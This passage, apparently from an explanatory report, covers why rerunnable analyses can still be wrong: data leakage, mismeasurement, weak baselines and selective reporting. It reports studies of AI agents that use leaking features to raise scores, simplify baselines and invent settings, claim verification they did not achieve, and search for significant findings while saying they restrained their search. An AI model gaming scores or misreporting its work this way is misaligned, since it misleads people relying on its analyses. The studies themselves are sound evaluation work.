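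2. Run cross-validation on those 100 measurements, predicting that each held-out patient has the same disease status as the most similar patient in the training data.
3. Report the share of wrong predictions.

Over 50 simulated datasets, the average reported error was 3%.

The problem is in step 1. With 50 patients, the correlation between a random measurement and the disease has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Among 5,000 measurements, roughly 100 will reach 0.29 or more by luck, and the analyst keeps these. Their correlations come from all 50 patients, including those that step 2 later holds out. In a random ten of the patients, the chosen measurements still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the disease, whereas in new patients it would be zero. Together, the 100 measurements separate the two groups almost completely, even though each one separates them only slightly.

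Repeating step 1 inside the cross-validation, each time using only the training patients, fixes the problem. The reported error then returns to around 50%. Choosing measurements without considering which patients have the disease, for example by keeping those that vary most, would not have caused the problem.

Now let someone rerun the faulty script. With a fixed seed it returns the same false number every time. A new seed changes only how step 2 divides the patients. Step 1 makes no random draws, so the same 100 measurements go forward. Write e for the true error rate and ê(D, s) for the rate that the script reports with data D and seed s. The average over K seeds is

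(1/K) × [ê(D, s₁) + ê(D, s₂) + … + ê(D, s_K)].

As K grows, this average settles near 3% rather than at e = 50%, so running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Running the whole script on new data doesn't reveal leakage either. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation that generated many datasets, each with 20 random profiles of 6,000 genes, and arbitrarily labelled half the profiles "Class 1" and half "Class 2". When the analysts chose genes using the full data and then cross-validated, 90.2% of the datasets gave no errors. When they included the choice of genes in the cross-validation, the median was 11 errors out of 20, about what guessing would give. Individual datasets still ranged from 0 to 20 errors, so even a correct procedure can give a badly misleading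 estimate with so few cases.

Leakage can therefore survive a test that looks like replication. A colleague who runs the whole hospital script on next year's discharges repeats the leak and may report that the finding held up. If the agent chose its predictors on the full table, the colleague can expose the error by using this year's fitted model, unchanged, to predict next year's patients. But this won't expose the leak from the nurse's call, because next year's table will contain that column too. That leak becomes obvious only when somebody tries to use the model on the day of discharge and finds the column empty.

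The error also occurs in real studies. Simon discusses a breast cancer study that estimated how often its gene-based predictor misclassified patients who stayed free of disease. The estimate was 27% (12 of 44) when cross-validation left out gene selection and 41% (18 of 44) when it included it. The researchers published both figures, but the correct one appeared only in supplementary material on a website, and the incorrect one got more attention.

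### The cancer microbiome

In March 2020, *Nature* published a study by Poore and colleagues that claimed to recognise cancers by the microbes in them. It used 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour and normal tissue, and covered 33 types of cancer. Most of its models were 95% to 100% accurate. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues re-examined the original data because many of the models relied on organisms that nobody had ever found in people, including some from the ocean and extreme environments. They found two separate errors.

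The first was a measurement error, not a leak. Poore and colleagues started with the DNA fragments in each sample that a program could not match to the human genome. Such matching is imperfect, and in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million of the leftover fragments per sample were human. Poore and colleagues then compared the fragments with a database of microbial genomes that did not include the human genome. Many of the bacterial entries were unfinished drafts contaminated with human DNA, so human fragments matched them and were counted as bacteria. For bladder cancer, Poore and colleagues reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

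The leak came in the next step, normalisation, which was supposed to remove technical differences between batches of samples. The raw count for Hepandensovirus, a shrimp virus, was zero in all 79 adrenal tumours and in every other sample but one. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A model could then identify 90% of the adrenal tumours by their value for a virus that none of them contained. Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly how this happened, but they suspect the normalisation method, which was "supervised", meaning it used information about the samples' groups when adjusting the counts.

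They then tested how well a model could perform using only such artificial markers. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 groups of microbes for which every raw count was zero, and ran the original classification code on the normalised values. This is close to a null-data test, which runs a pipeline on data without any signal. The code produced a classifier for each of 32 cancer types. The median classifier recognised 94% of the tumours of its own type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 types, the classifier performed at least as well as in the published study.

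Rerunning the code thus reproduced the high accuracy without any real signal in the data. Splitting the normalised table into training and test sets would not have exposed the problem, because both sets would have contained the markers. The data had to be split before normalisation.

More than a dozen other studies had meanwhile used the data, some taking the inflated counts and others the normalised values, for example to predict survival. One breast cancer model included a microbe that lives in hot deep-sea vents. A later team could write flawless code, split its patients correctly and publish everything, and still inherit the leak from the downloaded file.

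In February 2024, Poore's group published a response arguing that re-analysis with updated methods confirmed their original conclusion. *Nature* retracted the original paper that June, with the agreement of all its authors, after expert reviewers had examined both the criticism and the response. By then, according to Retraction Watch, other papers had cited it 610 times, and it had been key to the founding of a biotech start-up. A study that had reused the data was retracted in December 2025. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) reported in *Retraction Note* that they had re-analysed their data with an updated pipeline and could not reproduce their results.

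### Agents that pursue a score

Agents may pick up some leaks from the code they were trained on. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that AIDE and CatDB, two systems that write prediction pipelines, tend to join the training and test data before preprocessing. This is common on Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, where it does less harm because contestants receive the test cases without the answers and have to predict only those cases. A hospital, however, needs predictions for patients whose data it doesn't have yet. The paper gives only a handful of code examples from each system, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found no sign that two AI scientist systems peeked at test data when they could have.

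*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests more systematically whether agents choose leaking features when those features improve their score. In the main experiment, an agent must predict which patients will die in hospital. The admissions are synthetic, so the researchers know which features leak. Diagnoses present on admission are legitimate features, but length of stay, procedures and later complications leak because they don't exist yet on the day of admission. The agent inspects the data with Python, then submits its choice of features, model and evaluation method.

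Its goal is to maximise AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Bao and colleagues ran each agent ten times under each instruction, and the table shows the number of runs with at least one leaking feature:

| Instruction | DeepSeek V3 (August 2026) | GPT-4o (August 2026) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
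|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score; no prediction time given | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a warning that a program will check for leaks | 5 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Maximise the score, revising the model after a program reports violations | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

Adding one sentence about the time of prediction took the two newer models from leaking in every run to leaking in none. In a separate chat test, a Claude model, Fable 5.1, did not leak under either of the first two instructions. However, zero leaks in ten runs is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%, and the full logs of the August runs are not available.

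Optimizing for the score encourages leakage, even without a language model. A simple procedure that repeatedly added whichever feature most improved AUROC selected every leaking feature in all ten runs. Switching to another accuracy measure made no difference.

The top row could show a failing of the agents or of the request. Nobody had told the agents when the prediction would be made, and a model that predicts halfway through a stay might legitimately use procedures. Using the length of stay is harder to excuse, because nobody knows it until the patient has left or died. Bao and colleagues don't attribute intent to the agents and describe the problem as a badly specified objective. The hospital manager's request was better specified, because it named the day of discharge.

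Leakage is hard to detect from the score alone. Bao and colleagues repeated the test on MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, using 430,731 admissions, 2% of which ended in death. The leaking features raised AUROC by only 0.07 but raised another measure, AUPRC, by 0.38. AUPRC is more sensitive when deaths are rare because it depends on how many of the patients a model flags as high-risk really die. A reader who saw only the AUROC would have little reason to suspect that most of the model's apparent skill in identifying the patients who die might disappear in use.

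Bao and colleagues call LeakBench a testbed and not yet a validated benchmark. They based its rules on published guidelines for clinical prediction, but independent experts have not confirmed that they would apply the rules in the same way or label the same features as leaks.

### What a leakage checker can detect

The program that checks for leaks in LeakBench works from dates. Let t* be the time of prediction and tⱼ the time at which feature j becomes known. The feature's availability is

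aⱼ = 1 if tⱼ ≤ t*, and aⱼ = 0 otherwise.

When the agent builds a feature from others, the new feature gets the lowest availability among its sources. A "risk score" that combines age with length of stay therefore gets 0, and the program rejects it. The program also rejects any constructed feature whose sources the agent doesn't declare. This method is more robust than a list of forbidden names. When the researchers gave the leaking features harmless names, such as "severity index" for length of stay, the list went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none. The program that used dates still caught it in all ten.

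But it assumes that the sources an agent declares are correct, so it could miss a leak if they are false. It also doesn't cover leaks that the agent's code introduces while preparing the data, for example by filling in missing values before the split.

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that enters Kaggle contests by writing a script and improving one block of it at a time. Before each script runs, a language model extracts the block that prepares the data, checks it for leakage and rewrites it if necessary. In one example, the script joined the training and test data and filled in missing ages with the median of the combined data. The model changed the code to calculate the median from the training data alone and apply it to the test data.

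That leak probably does little harm, since adding the test cases rarely moves a median by much and the median contains no information about the outcome. Other leaks are serious. In a contest to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship had vanished into another dimension, the agent, working without the checker, built new features from the outcome itself. The model's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8% on the validation data, the labelled cases the agent used to judge its own progress, but fell from 80.3% to 73.4% on the test data, which had no outcome column. Without separate test data, nobody would have noticed that the model was getting worse.

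This kind of checker can catch errors in the order of operations, because the code shows that order. In the hospital script, it could find that the agent filled in missing ages before splitting the table, or that it calculated a feature from the date of the next admission. MLE-STAR's checker reads only the block that prepares the data, so it could miss a leak elsewhere, such as in a later block that chooses features using all the patients.

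Other leaks can't be seen in the code. A line that adds the nurse's call to the model looks like a line that adds the patient's age, and the checker would need information about when nurses make their calls. To find that one patient has records under two numbers, it would need to examine the data. Whether the test patients resemble the patients the hospital wants predictions for depends on the manager's plans. In the studies that reused the cancer data, the leak was already in the file before their code ran.

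Kapoor and Narayanan propose making analysts put this knowledge in writing. Their "model info sheet" has 21 questions, and analysts must use their answers to argue that the model is free of each type of leakage. An agent could fill one in for the hospital, including a justification for every feature. It could also get the answers wrong, so somebody would have to compare them with the code and the data. Princeton University notes that this comparison is possible only if the analysis is computationally reproducible.

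## What happens when the pipeline measures the wrong thing?

A pipeline can be free of leaks and coding mistakes and still calculate something other than what the question asks about. "Readmission" is a concept, and the hospital agent has to turn it into a rule that a script can apply to every row, such as "the next admission began no more than 30 days after this discharge". This is operationalisation. The agent decides what should count as a readmission, then picks the columns, units and filters that are supposed to find those cases. It can go wrong at either point, and the script will usually run all the same:

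| Fault | Example from the hospital script |
|---|---|
| Wrong column | The script looks for the end of the next stay instead of its start, so it misses a patient who came back on day 28 and stayed a week. |
| Wrong unit | The software returns the gap between two dates in hours, and the script keeps gaps of up to 30. |
| Wrong filter | The script drops rows with no next admission as "incomplete", which removes everyone who stayed out of hospital. |
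| Wrong denominator | The script divides readmissions by patients instead of discharges, so one patient can add several readmissions but counts only once below the line. |
| Wrong cohort | The script includes patients who died during their stay. They got no call and could not return, so the group without calls looks healthier. |
| Misread name | The column "called" marks every attempt, including unanswered ones, and the agent treats them all as conversations. |
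| Poor proxy | Returns to this hospital stand for returns to any hospital. |

Some of these faults are easy to notice. The wrong filter might make it seem that most of the remaining patients return within 30 days, which the manager would know can't be right. But the wrong column might move the result by only half a point, which nobody would question.

### One outcome, two signs

Suppose, with new invented numbers, that nurses called after 4,000 of the 8,000 discharges. They skipped most patients who had a chemotherapy session booked, because the ward would see them soon anyway. The agent can count every return within 30 days or leave out the booked ones:

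| Definition of readmission | Called (4,000) | Not called (4,000) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All returns | 480 (12.0%) | 664 (16.6%) | −4.6 points |
| Unplanned returns only | 440 (11.0%) | 360 (9.0%) | +2.0 points |

The calls seem to prevent readmissions under the first definition and to cause them under the second. The two scripts differ by one condition, and each reproduces its results exactly when rerun.

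The difference of −4.6 points comes from the way the nurses chose whom to call. Of the 664 returns in the group without calls, 304 were booked sessions, compared with 40 in the group that got calls. The difference of +2.0 points isn't necessarily the effect of the calls either, since the nurses may have called the patients who worried them most. If the agent also removes patients with booked returns from the denominators, the rates are 11.1% with calls (440 of 3,960) and 9.7% without (360 of 3,696), and the difference shrinks to +1.4 points.

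### Wrong measures and disputable ones

Whether a measure is right depends on the question it is meant to answer. A phone call can't be expected to prevent a session the patient had already booked, so counting those sessions is a mistake for the manager's question. Counting all returns would have been correct if the question had been how many beds to keep free.

Informed people could choose either to keep patients with booked returns in the denominator or to drop them, just as Gao and Xiao's 150 agents could count trading volume in dollars or in shares. The wording of the question, the documentation of the file or the data themselves can settle whether a measure is wrong. When such evidence can't settle the choice between two measures, the analyst should say which one the analysis uses and, ideally, report the result under both.

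In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the data, code and text of eight published studies of mouse brains. The agents had to convert each dataset into a common format for training a decoder, a model that predicts what a mouse saw or did from the activity of its neurons. Each agent made three attempts at each dataset. Two people then compared 1,236 of the agents' decisions with handwritten reference solutions and graded each decision as incorrect, concerning, ok, a match or better than the reference.

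Some agents gave a variable in seconds where the reference used minutes. This was valid because the instructions named no unit and the decoder works equally well with either. Another agent made an error by averaging brain activity over 750-millisecond blocks, which removed much of the variation that the recordings were meant to capture.

The two graders agreed on 90% of decisions when their grades are reduced to acceptable or not, but high agreement was easy to reach because most decisions were acceptable. Of the 159 decisions that the first grader faulted, the second faulted only 95. Even people with a reference solution disagree about when a disputable choice becomes a wrong one.

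### How agents misread data

All 48 runs in the mouse study produced data in the required format and trained the decoder. Only 11 passed every automatic check of the dataset's size and the decoder's accuracy, though these checks also rejected some valid alternatives. Zhang and Branson sorted the faulty decisions by cause. Most concerned which data to keep, what time resolution to use, how to process raw recordings or what the variables meant, and few were failures to run code.

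The filtering errors varied from run to run. Codex kept only selected neurons in a dataset that was supposed to serve many later analyses, using a different rule each time, and one run left out the primary visual cortex. In a typical processing error, a camera had dropped a few frames, and two of Claude Code's runs spread the remaining frames evenly over the recording, so the measured movements no longer lined up with the brain activity.

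Simpler errors came from wrong assumptions about what the data meant. One dataset codes a choice to the left as +1 and a choice to the right as −1. All three Claude Code runs assumed the opposite, and one stated this as fact in a comment. Codex found the convention in the lab software's source code and got it right every time. In another dataset, a field named "R" marks the trials on which the mouse was supposed to lick to the right. Four of the six runs used it as the side the mouse actually licked.

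Decoder accuracy doesn't reliably reveal such errors. A decoder learns swapped labels as easily as correct ones, so swapping left and right throughout doesn't lower its accuracy. The agent that averaged over 750 milliseconds got a more accurate decoder than the reference solution did.

Agents sometimes noticed a distinction in the documentation but didn't apply it in their analysis. One dataset includes sessions in which up to eight layers of the brain were recorded at once, with a separate file for each layer. All six runs treated every file as a separate session, although each agent had explained the difference between files and sessions in its own notes.

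Newer models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6) with revised instructions made better decisions on average, and the best combination reached a mean score of 91%. But again only 11 of 48 runs passed every automatic check. Asking another agent to review the work was unreliable. When reviewing without the reference solutions, Claude caught 28% of the decisions the first grader had faulted and Codex caught 56%. Most of their objections were to decisions the grader had accepted.

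Silent errors in astrophysics can be very large. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, a research agent for cosmology, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very old model. Fourteen tasks required calculations with a standard cosmology program. Without the program's documentation, about 47% of runs finished with mostly correct settings but returned wrong numbers. With the documentation, the agent scored close to full marks on most tasks. On one of the remaining tasks, most runs left out a single option, and their results were off by a factor of about 100,000.

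In a harder task, the agent had to use observations of exploding stars to estimate dark energy's share of the universe and the Hubble constant, the universe's current expansion rate. The observations can't determine the Hubble constant without an independent measure of distance, because changing the expansion rate has the same effect on them as changing the stars' intrinsic brightness. Rawat and Flek deliberately made the request naive, and a careful analyst would have pointed out the problem.

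All four completed runs reported a value anyway, but it reflected only the range the analysis had allowed from the start, 50 to 90. The midpoint of that range, 70, is close to accepted estimates, so a number that contains no information from the data can look like a successful measurement. The same runs estimated the share of dark energy accurately and almost identically each time, which would make the first value look more trustworthy than it was.

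An agent's assurance that it has checked its work is weak evidence that the work is correct. In *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (2026), an agent under a deliberately lax policy reported that a black hole shone at 560 times its theoretical limit. The correct figure was about half the limit. The agent wrote in its verification note that it had confirmed the formula and the units.

More capable models avoid some errors of this kind. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions about scientific datasets and labelled the first error in each wrong answer according to whether it concerned the scope of the question, the variables, the method, the relationship between variables or the conclusion. The two small Llama models often chose the wrong variables, with error rates frequently above 30%. Stronger models did so less often but still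 picked unsuitable methods or misjudged how variables were related. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, answered 95% of descriptive questions correctly but only 35% of predictive ones.

This seems to conflict with the mouse study, in which strong agents repeatedly misread variables. The difference probably comes largely from the data. Shi and colleagues ran their main tests on synthetic datasets, for which they had specified the type, unit and range of every variable. In a real research file, a column's meaning may depend on a convention that only one laboratory uses. The models also answered in a single response, so the results don't show what an agent could do by running code and inspecting the output.

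### Checks while the analysis runs

An agent that misreads a column will often misread it again when it checks its own work. The software that runs the agent's code can independently check some of the agent's choices. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, RADAR, and reports how many silent errors it prevented.

The evaluation used 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, ranging from cleaning data and fitting models to answering questions from large collections of mixed files. The main comparison was with DS-STAR, an agent that already checks its plans and results repeatedly as it works. Both systems used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

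Yan and colleagues looked for silent errors among the runs that scored zero against the benchmark's answers. Of DS-STAR's 580 zero-scored runs, 405 were silent errors. The true number may be higher, because the count excludes wrong results that earned partial credit, or lower, if some answers marked incorrect came from a defensible reading of the question.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 |
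| Tasks with no result | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| – wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| – wrong transformation of the data | 12.4% | 3.7% |

RADAR first profiles every file, recording what each part contains, where it is and how much of it the profile covers. The agent then works using eight types of operation, such as loading a table, listing the values in a column or running a database query, and must declare which tables each operation uses. Before running a query, RADAR checks it against its records of those tables. If it finds a conflict, it rejects the query and returns the reason to the agent.

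Suppose the agent asks for rows in which the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". An ordinary database would return an empty table, and the agent might report that there were no American cases. Let d be the number of distinct values in the column, L the set of values that RADAR has listed and v the value in the query. RADAR rejects the query only if

|L| = d and v is not in L.

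The first condition means that the list is complete. If RADAR has only part of the column, it lets the query through, because "United States" might appear further down.

Other checks cover how tables are combined. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. An agent without RADAR combined every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and delivered a tidy table of 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same operation for lacking a rule to pair the rows, and the agent using RADAR then matched them by rank. When a result is suspicious but could be correct, such as a query that finds no rows, RADAR adds a diagnosis and leaves the decision to the agent.

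Both halves of the system reduced silent errors. Without the checks and repairs, the number of silent errors rose from 289 to 377. Without the initial exploration of the files, it rose to 409, about the same as for DS-STAR. Showing the agent what the data contain therefore prevented at least as many errors as the later checks and repairs.

Even with RADAR, more than a quarter of the tasks ended in a silent error. Errors of scope or selection hardly declined, probably because they often involve no conflict between the code and the data. In the hospital script, RADAR could reject a filter for "yes" in a column that contains only "Y" and "N", but it would have no basis for rejecting a line that counts booked chemotherapy as a readmission, because the dates are real and the query is well formed. RADAR also skips a check when the check doesn't support the query's structure or the necessary observations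 are missing. On one benchmark, replacing DeepSeek with GPT-5.6 Luna raised RADAR's score only from 0.723 to 0.738, so a different model helped little with the remaining tasks.

### Language models as measuring instruments

Sometimes no column contains the concept. If the hospital's table doesn't show which returns were planned, the agent might have a language model label each return "planned" or "unplanned" from the patient's notes. The model is then a measuring instrument inside the pipeline. If the agent saves the labels, every rerun uses the same ones.

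The usual test compares a sample of the model's labels with those of human coders. Close agreement shows that the labeling is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results across coders or repeated measurements. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are valid, because the model may be responding to a surface cue, a feature of the text that often accompanies the concept being measured but isn't part of it.

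Suppose 400 patients in each group of 4,000 had an unplanned return, so the calls made no difference, and another 200 patients across both groups had a planned one. The model relies heavily on the word "appointment", which nurses often write in the notes after a call. It therefore labels 80 of the unplanned returns among called patients as planned, and gets everything else right. Its labels are correct in 920 of 1,000 cases, or 92%. But the measured rate of unplanned returns is now 8% with a call and 10% without, and the report credits the calls with a two-point reduction caused entirely by labelling errors. Calculating the error rate separately for each group would reveal the problem, which the overall figure hides.

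*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a real case with the same structure. Researchers had four language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories. In ten categories, the errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics. For low educational ambition, the errors were 48% more negative for refugees than for hosts, enough to reverse the sign of a relationship. A model trained on the human labels had biased errors in only one category, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the result.

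This case is less clear-cut than the invented one. The best language model scored only 0.41 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, so an ordinary comparison with human labels would already have raised doubts. The researchers also didn't establish which cues had caused the models' errors.

Humans and models can also agree because they make the same mistake. In another study that Pita discusses, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other but at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. Anyone who checked the model only against human raters would have mistaken this shared error for evidence of accuracy.

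The wording of the prompt also affects what the pipeline measures. In one study, a model labelled comments that appealed to respect for authority. It initially used the label 96% more often than human coders did, but 38% less often than they did after the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. The label for "care", a concept that models recognise more easily, stayed stable when the prompt changed, so the risk of mismeasurement from prompt wording depends on what the analyst wants to measure.

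Pita proposes breaking a concept into yes-or-no questions, requiring a quotation from the text for each answer, and combining the answers by an explicit rule. For a planned return, one question might be whether somebody had arranged this particular stay before the patient left. The quotation would let a reader see whether the model had relied on an unrelated "appointment". Pita accepts that an instrument can be fully open to inspection and still measure the wrong thing, and has not yet demonstrated the method from start to finish.

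Published research seldom tests its labels this closely. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 tasks. For 29 of the tasks, the researchers who ran them described the concept with only a word or short phrase. One prompt asked whether a post was "offensive" without defining the term. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed criteria for what to include and exclude.

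The papers reported no validation for eight tasks. For nearly all the others, they relied on comparison with reference labels, which varied in quality. One comparison used 50 of 68,000 posts. Some researchers took their reference labels from off-the-shelf software that they had mostly not tested on the task. Agreement with untested software shows little more than that two programs produce similar labels.

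Desai and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of evidence, but most of the tasks with any validation had only one. For the hospital's labels, a second kind could come from admission records, which show how each patient arrived and don't depend on a nurse's choice of words. Most patients whose return the model labelled "unplanned" should have arrived through the emergency department.

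## How can an unfair comparison or a selected result rerun perfectly?

A rerun repeats only the analysis that the agent kept, exactly as the agent set it up. The script therefore returns the reported numbers even if the agent handicapped one side of a comparison, tried 40 analyses and reported the most impressive one, or calculated the margin of error with the wrong formula.

### Weak baselines

Suppose the hospital agent has built a neural network that predicts readmission, this time without leaks, and the manager asks whether it beats logistic regression, the baseline. The agent tries 200 settings for the network and keeps the best. It runs logistic regression once, with the software's default settings. The scores below are invented AUROCs:

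| Model | Score | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, best of 200 settings | 0.74 | |
| Logistic regression, default settings | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Logistic regression, tuned with the same care | 0.73 | 0.01 |

Let a be the network's score, b the baseline's reported score and b* the score that the baseline would reach with equal effort. The reported gain is then

a − b = (a − b*) + (b* − b).

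The first bracket is the network's real advantage, 0.01, and the second is the baseline's handicap, 0.05. A rerun returns the same scores, 0.74 and 0.68, which confirms the gain of 0.06. It can't show how much of that gain comes from each bracket, because the agent never ran the model that would give b*.

The agent could also handicap the baseline by using different data. It might take the score for logistic regression from an old report that covers all wards, then test the network only on wards where readmissions are easy to predict. Both scores could be reproducible, but the difference between them would be weak evidence about which model is better.

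Published research contains many weak baselines. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several fields in which most of the apparent progress from deep learning (the use of large neural networks) disappeared in later tests. In research on recommendation systems, for example, six of the seven neural methods whose results could be reproduced often performed worse than simpler methods.

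Their own study covers 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which proposed a deep-learning method. They had Claude Opus 5 build a baseline for each task and measured how much of the published improvement it recovered:

strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial),

where "trivial" is the score of a fixed rule, such as always predicting the most common outcome. In the hospital example, logistic regression has a strength of 75% with default settings and 96% after tuning. Across the 36 tasks the median was 95.5%, and on 12 of them the baseline matched or beat the published method.

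These baselines were not always simple. The model could use anything that ran on an ordinary processor within 30 minutes, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. For most tasks, the model could also read the score it had to match. A match means that the published score alone is poor evidence that the task needs the new method. It doesn't prove that the original comparison was unfair, since the paper may have reported a strong baseline of its own.

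Agents sometimes weaken a baseline because the proper one is hard to build. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models, wrote the code. When an implementation failed or ran for too long, the coding agent tended to switch to something simpler. In one attempt, a baseline called Dreamer had an error, and the agent made a series of simplifications instead of fixing it. The agent also made up settings for baselines rather than using the planned ones.

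Three of the four attempts failed. A conference for papers with AI first authors accepted the fourth, which also passed the organisers' code audit. The human reviewer still noted that the paper mostly compared its method with simple baselines.

Agents seem to beat baselines less often when people supply them. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent the data, scoring code and baselines from five conference papers but withheld the papers' own methods. The agent beat the baselines in 1 of 15 evaluations. The tasks differ too much from those in other studies to show how much agents gain by choosing their own baselines, and agents have improved since that test in February.

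### The best of many attempts

A comparison can be fair in every detail and still mislead if it is one of many that the agent tried. Take 20 classifiers that guess at random, and test each on the same 1,000 cases, half of them positive. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but its measured accuracy varies by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 1.58 percentage points.

On average, the best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 20 classifiers therefore scores about 53%. The effect grows with the number of attempts and shrinks with the size of the test set:

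| Worthless classifiers tried | Best score, 100 test cases | Best score, 1,000 test cases | Best score, 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% | 51.3% |

Suppose the agent deletes the other 19 classifiers and delivers a script with only the winner. The script returns 53% on every rerun. A standard test of whether 53% is better than guessing gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, which would be correct if the agent had tried only one classifier. Running the winner on 1,000 new cases would expose the problem, because its expected score there is 50%.

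Significance tests work the same way. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. If the hospital agent tests 20 independent effects that are all truly zero, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The agent might report that calls work for patients over 75 who left on a Friday, and leave out the 19 groups in which it found nothing. If the groups overlap, the tests are not independent and the chance of a false alarm is usually lower, but the problem remains. The usual remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.0025, the chance of any false alarm falls to 4.9%. To apply this correction, a reader needs to know that there were 20 tests, but the final script contains only one.

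An analyst can also select a result by varying the prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who uses a language model in a study and finds no effect. The researcher then rewords the instructions, changes the output format or adjusts the model's randomness until the result is significant, and reports only that version. The hospital agent could do this with the prompt that labels returns as planned or unplanned, and the script would contain only the final wording.

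### How agents search for findings

Agents report chance findings when the request encourages it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's rate was 88%.

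The agents often tried to correct for running several tests, but this didn't solve the problem. An agent might look through a whole dataset, notice a promising pattern, run five tests related to it and correct for five. That correction doesn't account for everything the agent had seen before it chose those five tests.

Gunsilius and colleagues measure this kind of selection by resetting the agent and giving it the same request with different subsamples of the data. They check whether it chooses its original analysis more often when that analysis happens to look good. If there is no real effect, the p-value of an analysis fixed in advance falls below any threshold t with probability t. Bayes' rule gives the probability for an analysis that the agent selected:

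Pr(p ≤ t, given that the agent selected it) = t × λ,

where λ is the chance that the agent selects the analysis when p ≤ t, divided by its overall chance of selecting it. If λ is 1, the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result and the p-value needs no correction. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 should be 0.06.

When asked for the most statistically compelling result on data from a well-known minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its analysis when that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis consistently. On data about immigration and support for the welfare state, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's report that it restrained its search is therefore weak evidence that it did.

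An agent can also search selectively when nobody has asked for an exciting result. In Miao, Pritchard and Zou's *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a dataset, a question, instructions to analyse the data rigorously, and a short statement of a belief, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and reported one of the 100 models.

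Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing effects of immigration. The gap between the two groups averaged 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same data. It was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose which model to report. One agent accepted a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support, while another saw essentially the same estimate, attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Shuffling the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes made the gap smaller but did not eliminate it.

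An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses across four questions. For a sample of 40, most of the human reviewers agreed in 31 cases. The reviewers saw a description of the reported model but not the other 99 the agent had fitted, and the reported model was often defensible. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models, so the experiment doesn't show how widely agents search when left alone. It does show that such a search is quick and cheap, since each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

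### Standard errors that ignore groups

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. The usual formula assumes that observations are independent, so an agent that applies it to grouped data gets the same wrong number on every run.

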